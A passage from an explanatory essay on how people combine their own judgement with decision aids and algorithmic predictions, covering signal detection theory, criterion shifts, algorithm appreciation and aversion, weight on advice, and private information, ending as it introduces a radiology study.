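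The screener also needs a criterion, the number above which they say "knife". Saying "knife" is a hit if the bag contains one and a false alarm if it doesn't. With a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion halfway between the two curves, the screener catches 77% of knives and stops 23% of harmless bags. Raising the criterion by half a standard deviation lowers these rates to 60% and 11%, but doesn't change how well the screener can tell the bags apart.

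Researchers recover both quantities from the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and $c$ is the criterion's distance from the midpoint. A negative $c$ is liberal, meaning the person says "yes" on weak evidence, and a positive $c$ is conservative.

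The best criterion depends on how common knives are and how bad each error is. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard rule, which is to say "yes" when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

where $p$ is the share of bags with knives. If that share is 10% and both errors are equally bad, the image must be at least nine times more probable with a knife than without one. Evidence of that strength turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds.

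### How far should a verdict move the criterion?

In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model, in which a person with a yes/no aid has two criteria for how much evidence they need before saying "yes" themselves. They use the lower one after the aid says "yes" and the higher one after it says "no". The aid's answer doesn't change what the person can see in the image.

Take an aid that is right 93% of the time, both for bags with knives and for bags without. It says "yes" about 13 times as often when there is a knife (0.93 divided by 0.07). After a "yes", the screener should therefore demand 13 times less from the image, and after a "no", 13 times more. *Online Supplement 1*, a technical appendix hosted by the American Psychological Association, converts this into positions for the criterion. When knives are in half of the bags and the two errors are equally bad,

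$$c^*_{\text{yes}} = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{F_{\text{aid}}}{H_{\text{aid}}} \qquad\qquad c^*_{\text{no}} = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-F_{\text{aid}}}{1-H_{\text{aid}}}$$

where $d'$ is the screener's own sensitivity. For our screener, with a d′ of 1.5, the best criteria are −1.72 after a "yes" and +1.72 after a "no". The screener should overrule a "yes" only if the bag looks about one standard deviation less suspicious than the average harmless bag.

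A screener who used the aid perfectly would reach a d′ of 3.03, while the aid alone reaches 2.95. Most of the benefit therefore comes from following the aid, and the screener's own judgement adds very little. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that the gain over the better of the two is largest when person and aid are about equally good. Two detectors with a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, but a person with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2 can reach only 2.06. In the second case, if the person trusts the aid slightly too little, the pair does worse than the aid alone. This may partly explain why complementarity was so rare in experiments where the AI was much stronger than the person.

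The ideal user also defers to the aid a lot. When their first impression is right and the aid is wrong, they keep the right answer only 21% of the time, while Campagner and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance requires more than 50%. A screener who moves the criterion only half as far as they should would meet that standard. They keep a right first answer 59% of the time when the aid is wrong, and switch 76% of the time when the aid is right and they are wrong. But their d′ is 2.71, which is lower than both the ideal user's and the aid's.

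*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to the advice itself, so that a "hit" is accepting correct advice and a "false alarm" is accepting wrong advice. When the AI was more accurate than the person, a general tendency to accept advice helped, and it helped more the better people were at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

### The blue and orange dots

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared real users of an aid with an ideal user. Participants imagined that they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral, and judged whether images of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was difficult because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. Participants practised both alone and with an aid that supposedly tested the mineral's chemistry, then made 100 judgements each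 way. They knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, saw its verdict before each image, and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

The aid's errors were independent of how the dots looked, so its evidence did not overlap with the person's, and the ideal way to combine the two is known exactly. In the first of three experiments, with 40 people, the aid gave a colour and the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". In the second, with 37 people, it gave only the colour. The third, with 36 people, brought back the number and added a running score, which rose five points for each right answer and fell five for each wrong one.

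The aid helped in all three. Without it, people recognised 82% to 83% of the orange images and mistook 13% to 14% of the blue ones for orange. With it, these rates were 89% to 90% and 8% to 10%, and d′ rose by an average of 0.54. But people would have done better by copying the aid every time, because it would have recognised about 93% of the orange images and mistaken only 7% of the blue ones for orange.

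Bartlett and McCarley then asked which simple strategy would produce sensitivity this low. They calculated the sensitivity each participant would have achieved under seven strategies, given that participant's unaided sensitivity. The table applies the same strategies to our screener, with a d′ of 1.5, and an aid with a d′ of 2.95. The last column gives the predicted d′ minus the measured d′, averaged across the three experiments, so a positive number means participants would have done better with that strategy.

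| Strategy | d′ in the example | Predicted minus measured d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting: combine both strengths of evidence, giving more weight to the better judge | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting: combine both strengths of evidence equally | 3.15 | 0.92 |
| Contingent criterion, with the ideal shift | 3.03 | 0.69 |
| Say "yes" if either the person or the aid does | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| Let the better judge decide every case | 2.95 | 0.29 |
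| Probability matching: if they disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | 2.80 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip: if they disagree, pick one at random | 2.09 | −0.27 |

The figure for optimal weighting is the most that any user could achieve with independent evidence:

$$d'_{\text{team}} = \sqrt{d'^{\,2}_{\text{person}} + d'^{\,2}_{\text{aid}}} = \sqrt{1.5^2 + 2.95^2} \approx 3.31$$

It requires an aid that reports the strength of its evidence, because a yes-or-no answer leaves out some of that information. Choosing between the two judges' answers by coin flip gives the average of their hit rates and the average of their false-alarm rates. In the example these are 85% and 15%, which is much worse than the aid alone.

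People's measured sensitivity was closest to what probability matching and the coin flip predict, the two least efficient strategies on the list. Seeing the strength numbers didn't help, since the aid raised sensitivity (d′) by 0.48 in the first experiment, where people saw them, and by 0.55 in the second, where they didn't. The score in the third experiment made no clear difference.

People used an aid inefficiently in every format that Bartlett (2018) tried in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*: raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, words, and words combined with a spatial display. Difficulty interpreting a figure like 2.14 therefore probably doesn't fully explain the inefficiency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found no benefit from showing an aid's confidence when people managed uncrewed vehicles. It notes that graded alarms did help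 in some earlier studies where people had a second task to do at the same time, perhaps because they had less time to check the advice themselves.

To reach the optimal benchmark, people would need to know how noisy their own impressions were, how noisy the aid's evidence was, and how to weight the two. However, they needed none of this to go with whichever was more accurate, themselves or the aid, and they had both the aid's stated accuracy and feedback on every trial. A better excuse is that they had little reason to copy the aid. They received ten dollars however well they did, they couldn't exchange their points for anything, and the instructions encouraged them to use their own best judgement. Some may have felt that repeating the aid's answer wasn't doing the task.

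### What does a shifted criterion prove?

The participants seem to have done poorly because they shifted their criteria in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. When the aid's answer was "orange", their average criterion was −0.54 and the ideal was −1.19. When it was "blue", their average was 0.60 and the ideal was 1.19. Earlier studies had found the same thing. It resembles "sluggish beta", a more general tendency for people to adjust their criterion too little, even without an aid, when signals become more common or one kind of error has worse consequences.

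We would expect this pattern from someone who treats the verdict as evidence but underestimates its strength. But Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy of tending to agree with the aid will make the criterion appear to shift. Suppose our screener always keeps the criterion in the middle and flips a coin to decide whenever the aid disagrees. After the aid says "yes", they say "yes" to 89% of the bags with knives and 61% of those without. For these rates, the standard formula gives a criterion of −0.75, and after a "no" it gives +0.75. A researcher would therefore find a large shift towards the aid, even though the screener never changed how much evidence they required.

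The size of the criterion shift can rule out some strategies. Probability matching came closest to predicting participants' sensitivity, but it would have produced far larger shifts than Bartlett and McCarley saw, so participants probably weren't using it. The screener who moves the criterion half as far as they should reaches a d′ of 2.71, almost the same as the 2.80 of the one who matches probabilities, but only the first is more likely to overrule the aid when the image is clear.

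Bartlett and McCarley therefore fitted two more flexible models. In one, a version of the contingent criterion model, each person could have their own criteria after each verdict. In the other, each person deferred to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements. The models scored almost the same, 2375 and 2374, on a measure of fit that penalises complexity, where lower is better and a difference of at least 3 is considerable evidence. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first model because the second fitted best only if people's rates of deference were spread evenly from never to always, which they found implausible. But people may differ that much, so this is weak evidence for the contingent criterion model.

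A better test is to look at when people overrule the aid. Someone who shifts their criterion will overrule it mainly when their own evidence is strong, while someone who defers at random will overrule it just as often when they are unsure. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) varied how hard it was for people to classify numerical readings as signal or noise. They compared a shifting criterion, deference on some trials, and a mixture in which people choose randomly between the two on each trial. The mixture fitted best, which suggests that on some trials people weighed the aid's verdict against what they saw, and on others they just adopted it.

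None of the three models accounts for the possibility that people examine the evidence less carefully when they have an aid. In a 1974 experiment that Meyer and Kuchar describe, people listened for a faint sound with help from a visual cue. When the cue was highly reliable, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, although the sound alone was still the better guide. If this happens in other experiments, a person's sensitivity without the aid overstates what they contribute with it, and poor team performance may result from inattention as well as from combining the information badly.

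Response times may help to separate these explanations. In evidence accumulation models, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then answers. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* explains that these models can distinguish a person who starts out leaning towards one answer from one who needs less evidence for any answer, because the two produce different patterns of speed and accuracy. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes one of these models for decision aids, such as those that warn air traffic controllers when two flight paths may come too close. Researchers can also ask people for their beliefs before and after a recommendation.

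### Better aids, less efficient use

If people treat a verdict as evidence, their response should depend on how reliable the aid is. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2020) gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved sensitivity, but people fell far short of ideal performance with them and came close to it with the 60% aid.

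A nearly useless aid is easy to use well because the right response is to more or less ignore it. Our screener, who scores 1.5 alone, could reach at most about 1.55 with an aid that is 60% accurate, 2.3 with one that is 85% accurate and 3.5 with one that is 96% accurate. A screener who ignored the aid would lose almost none of the possible sensitivity at 60% and more than half of it at 96%. People who give every aid roughly the same modest weight will therefore come close to the best possible score when the aid is poor, but fall well short of it when the aid is good.

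Meyer and Kuchar describe experiments in which a red or green light advised people whether to run a simulated production process. People kept responding to the light even when it had no connection with the true state of the system, an error called automation bias. When the light was informative, they responded to it less than they should have, which is called automation neglect. In these tasks, both errors arose because people adjusted to the aid's reliability, but not enough.

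*Leaving money on the table* (2025) also examined the difficulty of the person's own task. Its 127 participants were furthest from the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The second result makes sense because, under the formula for the ideal criterion, people should move further towards the aid's verdict when their own evidence is worse. Halving their d′ doubles the correct shift. In both cases, people didn't increase their dependence on the aid enough, and they lost a substantial amount of accuracy as a result.

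People also need a chance to learn how reliable an aid is. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had people classify shapes with aids that were right 82% or 50% of the time. In their first experiment, each aid had its own session. When a second experiment mixed aids of different reliability at random, reliability made less difference to how people performed. The researchers had removed four of the 36 participants from the first experiment because these four were wrong more than half the time on hard shapes when the better aid was wrong. They took this as a sign that the four weren't doing the task properly, but an ideal user with poor evidence of their own would also repeat most of a good aid's errors.

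### Bags and faces

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) tested a less artificial task than the dots. Participants looked for knives in coloured X-ray images of bags, again with a 93% reliable aid that gave only a verdict. Three experiments varied when the verdict appeared, how certain people were about what they were looking for, and how common knives were, but none of this made much difference. Performance was closest to the coin-flip model, which is even less efficient than what Bartlett and McCarley found with the dots.

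Face matching gives similar results. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people used a face recognition system to help them judge whether two photographs showed the same person. They consistently did worse than the system alone, and their performance was again closest to the least efficient models.

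Individuals vary a lot around these averages. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, another face-matching study, 46.3% of participants did at least as well with the system as the system did alone, although the average participant did not. People who said they trusted the system gained more from it but also seemed more likely to accept its errors, which can be a worthwhile tradeoff when the aid is this accurate.

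Zhou's (2026) *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* reports a more favourable result from a simulation of subway security. With yes/no alarms, people and the aid together had a d′ about 70% higher than the aid alone when the aid was 70% reliable, and 11% higher when it was 90% reliable. When the alarm also showed whether the system was confident, people and the 90% reliable aid together had a d′ of 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone. But there were only six people at each level of reliability, and none of them worked without an aid, so we don't know how much of the success came from screeners who were already better than the aid. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, which makes it easier for the remaining teams to beat the aid.

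### When accuracy stays the same

An aid can change which errors people make without changing how many. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between groups. But people who received recommendations had a lower criterion than those working alone, meaning they were more inclined to say the theme was present. The criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference to the criterion.

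Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. It is less clear whether it did any harm, because the baseline criterion was very conservative, at 1.16. People had been missing many themes that were present, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. The result also differs from the contingent criterion model, in which the criterion falls after a "yes" and rises after a "no", and the two largely cancel out for a balanced aid. An overall fall suggests that the AI gave "yes" more often than "no", or that people found its "yes" more persuasive.

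In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people saw either a similarity score from a face recognition system or only its verdict. Their sensitivity was about the same with both, but the verdict made them more willing to say "match", and they missed more of the pairs that showed different people. With the score, they were more cautious when it was close to the system's threshold. This is a reason to show the score at borders, where a wrong "match" can let someone travel on another person's passport.

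## Do people know when to depart from a numerical prediction?

Someone who gets a yes-or-no verdict can only agree or disagree with it. With a numerical prediction they can also end up somewhere in between, and the weight on advice measures how far they moved. As a formula, it is

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{prediction} - \text{first estimate}}$$

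In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used this measure to test whether people take more advice from an algorithm than from other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They all then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below his true weight. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the number from earlier guesses, and others read that it was the average of those guesses. The average weight on advice was 0.45 among those told about an algorithm and 0.30 among the others. At these averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 if told the advice came from an algorithm, and to 149 if told it came from people.

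The right weight depends on how good the advice is. If everyone's guesses are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of $n$ other people's guesses should get a weight of $n/(n+1)$. That is 0.5 for one other person's guess and almost 1 for the average of 415 guesses. By this standard, participants gave the advice too little weight under both labels.

Logg and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments typically moved only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice. When the adviser is a single person, this sacrifices little accuracy, since moving 30% of the way reduces the expected squared error by 42%, compared with 50% for moving halfway. Moving so little sacrifices much more accuracy when the advice is far better than the person's own guess.

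### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Logg and colleagues call the preference for advice from an algorithm "algorithm appreciation". They found it in several tasks, including forecasting how high songs would rank in the charts and guessing how attractive one stranger would find another.

| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight on the algorithm | Weight on people |
|---|---|---|---|
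| A man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, with "another participant" as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A person's age, with an algorithm that averaged 314 guesses or one person's guess | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

In the first four rows, both groups received identical advice, so the difference comes from the label alone. In the last row, the advice itself also differed. The algorithm averaged the guesses of 314 people, while the human advice was the guess of one of those people, picked at random. The ideal weight therefore rises from 0.5 for the human advice to almost 1 for the algorithm's. Participants' weight rose by only 0.10, less than the label alone raised it in the other experiments. They preferred the algorithm's advice, but there is little sign that they allowed for how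 much more information it was based on.

This is why one person can show both appreciation and neglect. Participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to a person, yet they fell further short of the right weight with the algorithm (by 0.66) than with the person (by 0.26). Under the assumptions above, moving 34% of the way towards an average of 314 guesses reduces expected squared error by about 56%, while adopting the average would remove nearly all of the error. People in real crowds make some of the same errors, so adopting the average would help less, but moving only 34% of the way would still forgo a large improvement.

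A well-known earlier result seems to point the other way. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes. In the first study, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer. They received eight facts about each of a set of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how each had ranked among their classmates. They also had access to a statistical model built on the same kinds of facts, so they had no information about the applicants that the model lacked.

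Dietvorst and colleagues varied what participants saw before choosing whether to rely on the model. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw both sets of forecasts with the results, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then made one choice for ten further applicants, deciding whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

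Across five studies with 2,367 participants, the model was more accurate than the people. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow detour will usually dismiss the mistake, but may stop using a navigation system that picks the same detour.

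People who expected the model to be nearly perfect can reasonably lose some confidence when it makes errors. But those errors are no reason to prefer a forecaster who makes larger ones, and participants in the third group had the evidence to compare the two.

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw how well the algorithm had performed. Neither did the control groups in Dietvorst's studies, and they either preferred the algorithm or split about evenly. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as evidence that people avoid algorithms in general, when it showed that people avoid them after seeing them make errors. This misreading seems to be common. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the romantic attraction experiment, and on average they expected people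 to give more weight to human advice.

Whether people choose an algorithm's prediction also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues took one of Dietvorst's tasks, ranking American states by the number of departing airline passengers, and again gave participants no record of past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose to be paid according to the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. So some apparent distrust of algorithms may be attachment to one's own opinion, which also leads people to discount other people's advice.

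Studies also measure reliance on algorithms differently, which adds to the confusion. Dietvorst's participants had to choose between using only the algorithm's forecasts and using only their own. Someone who would move 40% of the way towards each prediction might well choose their own forecasts if they had to pick, and would then count as having rejected the algorithm.

Logg and colleagues gave 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same four problems: the photograph and three forecasts, one about Tesla's deliveries and two about world events. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. Among those who received the algorithm's advice, the professionals were less accurate on the forecasts than the public. Experts may have good private reasons to discount advice,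 but these experts' reasons don't seem to have helped them. However, the accuracy result rests on only three events, and one of them, concerning sanctions for cyber attacks, happened after the advice had put its chance at 12%.

Later experiments suggest that confidence and incentives matter as well as the label. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, Dargnies and colleagues studied 754 managers and found that the share who let an algorithm make hiring decisions rose from 34% to 50% when they learned how well they themselves had performed at hiring. In another of the journal's experiments, Greiner and colleagues found that people estimating Airbnb rental prices relied more on an algorithm when their pay depended on performance. In both experiments, people relied more on the algorithm although its advice hadn't improved.

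Whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a human may also matter less than the debate suggests. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave an average weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert.

### What an average weight hides

The average weight people give a prediction depends on both how many of them used it and how far those people moved towards it. An average of 0.4 could mean that every participant moved 40% of the way towards the prediction. It could also mean that 60% ignored the prediction and 40% adopted it, in which case nobody moved by the average amount. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, start from the observation that a user may ignore a suggestion or take it into account.

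In the photograph experiment, participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Weights spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of only 0.29, so many participants must have given the advice a weight near 0 or 1. For example, the average and standard deviation would be the same if 33% of participants ignored the advice, 44% moved exactly halfway towards it and 23% adopted it. The published figures don't show whether this happened, but they rule out everyone having moved a little under halfway.

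To find out whether people reasoned about the evidence, a researcher has to vary how informative the prediction is and see whether people change their weights. Even a complete list of weights wouldn't be enough to show this.

Common ways of cleaning the data can also hide good reasoning. Logg and colleagues followed the usual practice of replacing any weight below 0 with 0 and any weight above 1 with 1, which stops a few extreme answers from dominating the average. But a doctor who estimates 0.7, sees an independent prediction of 0.8 and correctly moves to 0.9 has a weight of about 2. Replacing that with 1 treats the doctor as having adopted the prediction. Someone who correctly moves away from a prediction has a negative weight, which is recorded as 0, the same as if they had ignored it.

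The formula also works poorly when the first estimate is close to the prediction. If they are two units apart, a change of one unit gives a weight of 0.5, and if they are equal, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* leaves out rounds in which the gap was less than five units and cuts off weights below 0 and above 1, which gives 0.44 for the human expert. It also fits a single weight to all the rounds together, which gives 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.71.

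The two methods differ because fitting a single weight gives more influence to rounds with large gaps. If a participant moves 2 units across a gap of 10 in one round and 24 units across a gap of 40 in another, the weights are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. The single weight that best fits both rounds by least squares is about 0.58. Both methods are valid, but comparing a study that used one with a study that used the other can be misleading.

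A person can also learn from a prediction without changing their estimate. If the prediction matches their first estimate, they may reasonably become more confident in that estimate, and the weight on advice doesn't measure this change in confidence. Participants in the photograph experiment reported how likely they thought their guess was to be within ten pounds of the truth. This rose from 71% to 80% after advice from the "algorithm" and from 71% to 75% after advice from "people".

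### One weight for every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested whether people depart from a prediction more when they have a reason to. Their hypothesis was that people follow "naïve advice weighting", in which they average their own prediction with the algorithm's and use the same weight in every case:

$$\text{final} = (1-w) \times \text{own prediction} + w \times \text{algorithm's prediction}$$

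The weight $w$ can differ between people. The rule is naïve because each person's $w$ stays the same whether or not they have useful information that the algorithm lacks.

In the first of three online experiments, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. An invented example shows how a constant weight leads to errors in a task like this. Suppose that expected demand depends on a public input and a private one:

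$$\text{expected demand} = 131 + 1.6 \times \text{public} + 0.75 \times \text{private}$$

The participant can see both inputs, but the algorithm uses only the public one. For a product with a public value of 50 and a private value of 100, the algorithm predicts 131 + 80 = 211, but the private input adds 75, so expected demand is 286. For a product with the same public value but a private value of 0, the algorithm again predicts 211, which equals expected demand.

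Suppose a participant initially guesses 260 for the first product and 185 for the second, then gives equal weight to their own guess and the algorithm's.

| | Private value 100 | Private value 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | 260 | 185 |
| Algorithm's prediction | 211 | 211 |
| Final answer with equal weights | 235.5 | 198 |
| Expected demand | 286 | 211 |
| Weight on advice that would have been right | −0.53 | 1 |

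The participant gives the prediction a weight of 0.5 for both products. For the first, this weight is too high, and it moves their estimate away from the right answer, raising their error from 26 to 50.5. For the second, it is too low, because they should have adopted the prediction in full. Agarwal and colleagues, who studied radiologists, call the first mistake automation bias and the second automation neglect. The average weight is still 0.5, which looks sensible even though both weights are wrong.

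The right answer for the first product is 286, which no weighted average of the guess (260) and the prediction (211) can reach. The two guesses differ by exactly 75, so this participant has understood the private input perfectly. Their only mistake is to think that the public input implies demand of 185 when it implies 211. The algorithm gets the public input right but leaves out the 75 that the private input adds.

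Averaging corrects half of the participant's mistake about the public input, a correction of 13, but it also discards half of what they know from the private input, a loss of 37.5. A better method uses the algorithm's 211 for the public input and adds the participant's 75 for the private input. The correction for overlap in the odds formula similarly keeps each side's separate evidence and counts the shared evidence once.

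*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) describes the same problem for averages of forecasts. The weight on a forecast applies both to information that the other forecasters share and to information that only this forecaster has. When the weights add up to 1, the average gives shared information the right influence but private information too little. Larger weights give private information more influence but count shared information more than once. They can still improve accuracy if the private information is valuable enough, but no choice of weights removes the tradeoff.

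People rarely know the exact effect of their private information, so they couldn't expect to add exactly 75. But even a rough adjustment would be better than averaging. Someone who added only 50 to the algorithm's 211 would reach 261, an error of 25, which is half the error from equal weights.

Another problem with a constant weight is that the best one depends on how often private information matters. Suppose that one product in five is like the first product and the rest are like the second. The participant's first guesses are wrong by 26 on average and the algorithm's predictions by 15. Someone who always gives the algorithm the same weight $w$, between 0 and 1, has an average error of $26 - 11w$, so the best weight is 1, which means adopting every prediction. If half of the products are like the first, the average error becomes $26 + 11.5w$, and the best weight is 0. In both cases, someone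 who adds the effect of the private information to the algorithm's prediction could get every answer right.

Choosing the weight case by case would reduce the error but not eliminate it. If one product in five were like the first, a participant who kept their own guess for those products and adopted the prediction for the others would have an average error of 5.2. All of that error would come from products whose right answer is outside the interval.

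Balakrishnan and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that people were biased towards giving the algorithm a constant weight. Participants stayed too close to the algorithm's prediction when their private information was valuable and departed from it too much when it wasn't. This bias increased their prediction error by between 20% and 61%.

This is stronger evidence about how people reason than an average weight would be, because the value of participants' private information varied while the algorithm's role stayed the same. A person who treated the prediction as evidence would have responded to that variation. Participants may still have used some of their private information. The participant in the example used it fully in both first guesses and halved its effect only when combining those guesses with the prediction.

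### Telling people what the algorithm leaves out

Constant weighting may be justified if people don't know what information the algorithm used. If it had already used the private input, adding 75 to its prediction would count that information twice. A participant who is unsure whether it did might reasonably choose an estimate between 211 and 286.

In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore tested feature transparency, which means telling people which inputs the algorithm uses. A company can do this even if nobody understands how the model uses those inputs. Prediction error fell by 25%, because participants became better at judging when and how far to depart from the algorithm.

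The improvement suggests that uncertainty about overlap was part of the problem, but it doesn't fully explain the example. When the private value is 0, it adds nothing to demand, so it doesn't matter whether the algorithm used it. A participant who knows that the algorithm handles the public input better than they do should then adopt its prediction in full rather than go only halfway.

In the third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged participants to use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction, instead of averaging that prediction with their own. This reduced prediction error by 34%. In the example, the participant would ask how much a private value of 100 should add to 211, rather than whether 260 or 211 was more believable.

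*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far they think an algorithm's prediction should move to account for information that the algorithm doesn't use (a "private information adjustment"). In the usual method, a person gives a complete forecast, and a company feeds it into the algorithm as another input. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error.

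The product example shows why this should work. Suppose a person's estimate of the public part is typically off by 20 and their estimate of the private part by 10, with the two errors independent. Their complete forecast is then typically off by about 22 ($\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2}$). An algorithm that has the exact value of the public part can subtract it from the forecast, but the person's error about that part remains. If the person states only the adjustment, the typical error is 10, because they no longer have to estimate something the algorithm already supplies.

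A related method helps managers who have useful information but struggle to turn it into a good stock order. The introduction to the special issue describes a system by Flicker (2025) that asks managers for forecasts, corrects them for bias and uses them to estimate the range of likely demand. In eight experiments, including some where the useful information came from images or sounds, this method consistently did better than both people's own orders and algorithmic benchmarks.

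*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its predictions, even slightly. But this control doesn't ensure that they change the right predictions.

Making a model more transparent isn't always better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a model. In the first, with 1,250 participants, some saw a model that used two facts about each apartment and others saw one that used eight. For each model, some participants saw the formula as well as the prediction, and others saw only the prediction. Everyone could see all eight facts, and the two models predicted the same price for each apartment,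 so only the presentation differed.

Participants who saw the formula with two facts were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions significantly more closely, even though doing so would have made their answers more accurate. The model's predictions were much too high for the last two apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Participants who saw a formula were less likely to correct this mistake than those who saw only the prediction.

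Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. Participants in the third experiment had to estimate each price before seeing the model, because the experiment measured weight on advice. They gave about the same weight to the simple formula as to the eight-fact model without a formula. But those who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had, possibly because they had looked at the apartment first.

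These results are consistent with the benefit of feature transparency, because the two kinds of transparency provide different information. People can use a list of inputs to see what the algorithm leaves out, which they need to know to use their private information, while a formula shows how the algorithm uses its inputs. In the apartment experiment, participants had no extra input that could improve the typical predictions, since the model made the same predictions with all eight facts as with two. To correct the model's two large mistakes, they had to notice that the formula didn't suit an apartment with so many bathrooms.

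Even a simple list of inputs can mislead people, because an algorithm may leave out a piece of information but use something closely related to it. A shop manager who knows about a local festival might see that "festivals" isn't on the list and raise the forecast. If the algorithm has already picked up the festival's effect from hotel bookings, the manager would be counting it twice. In the product example, however, the private input is a separate term in the equation, so a participant who knows that the algorithm leaves it out can safely add its whole effect.

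## Why did AI predictions not help radiologists on average?

The demand experiments used online participants, so they don't show whether trained experts make the same mistakes in their own work. Agarwal and colleagues tested 227 radiologists, most of them from companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's health system. Along with each X-ray, they saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition.

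The AI was CheXpert, a program from 2019 that researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image, whereas radiologists who saw the clinical history also had the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and notes from the doctor who ordered the X-ray. This information can change how they read an image. For example, a white patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the usual explanation, but if the patient has no cough, the patch is more likely to be blood and cancer becomes a more serious possibility.

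Before starting, all the radiologists watched a video about the AI, saw its output for 50 example patients, and had to answer questions correctly, including one on whether it used the clinical history. In the demand experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used had made their predictions more accurate. The radiologists already had this information, so ignorance of what the AI left out is not a good explanation for what follows. Neither is general distrust, since only 16% said in a closing survey that the AI was inaccurate.

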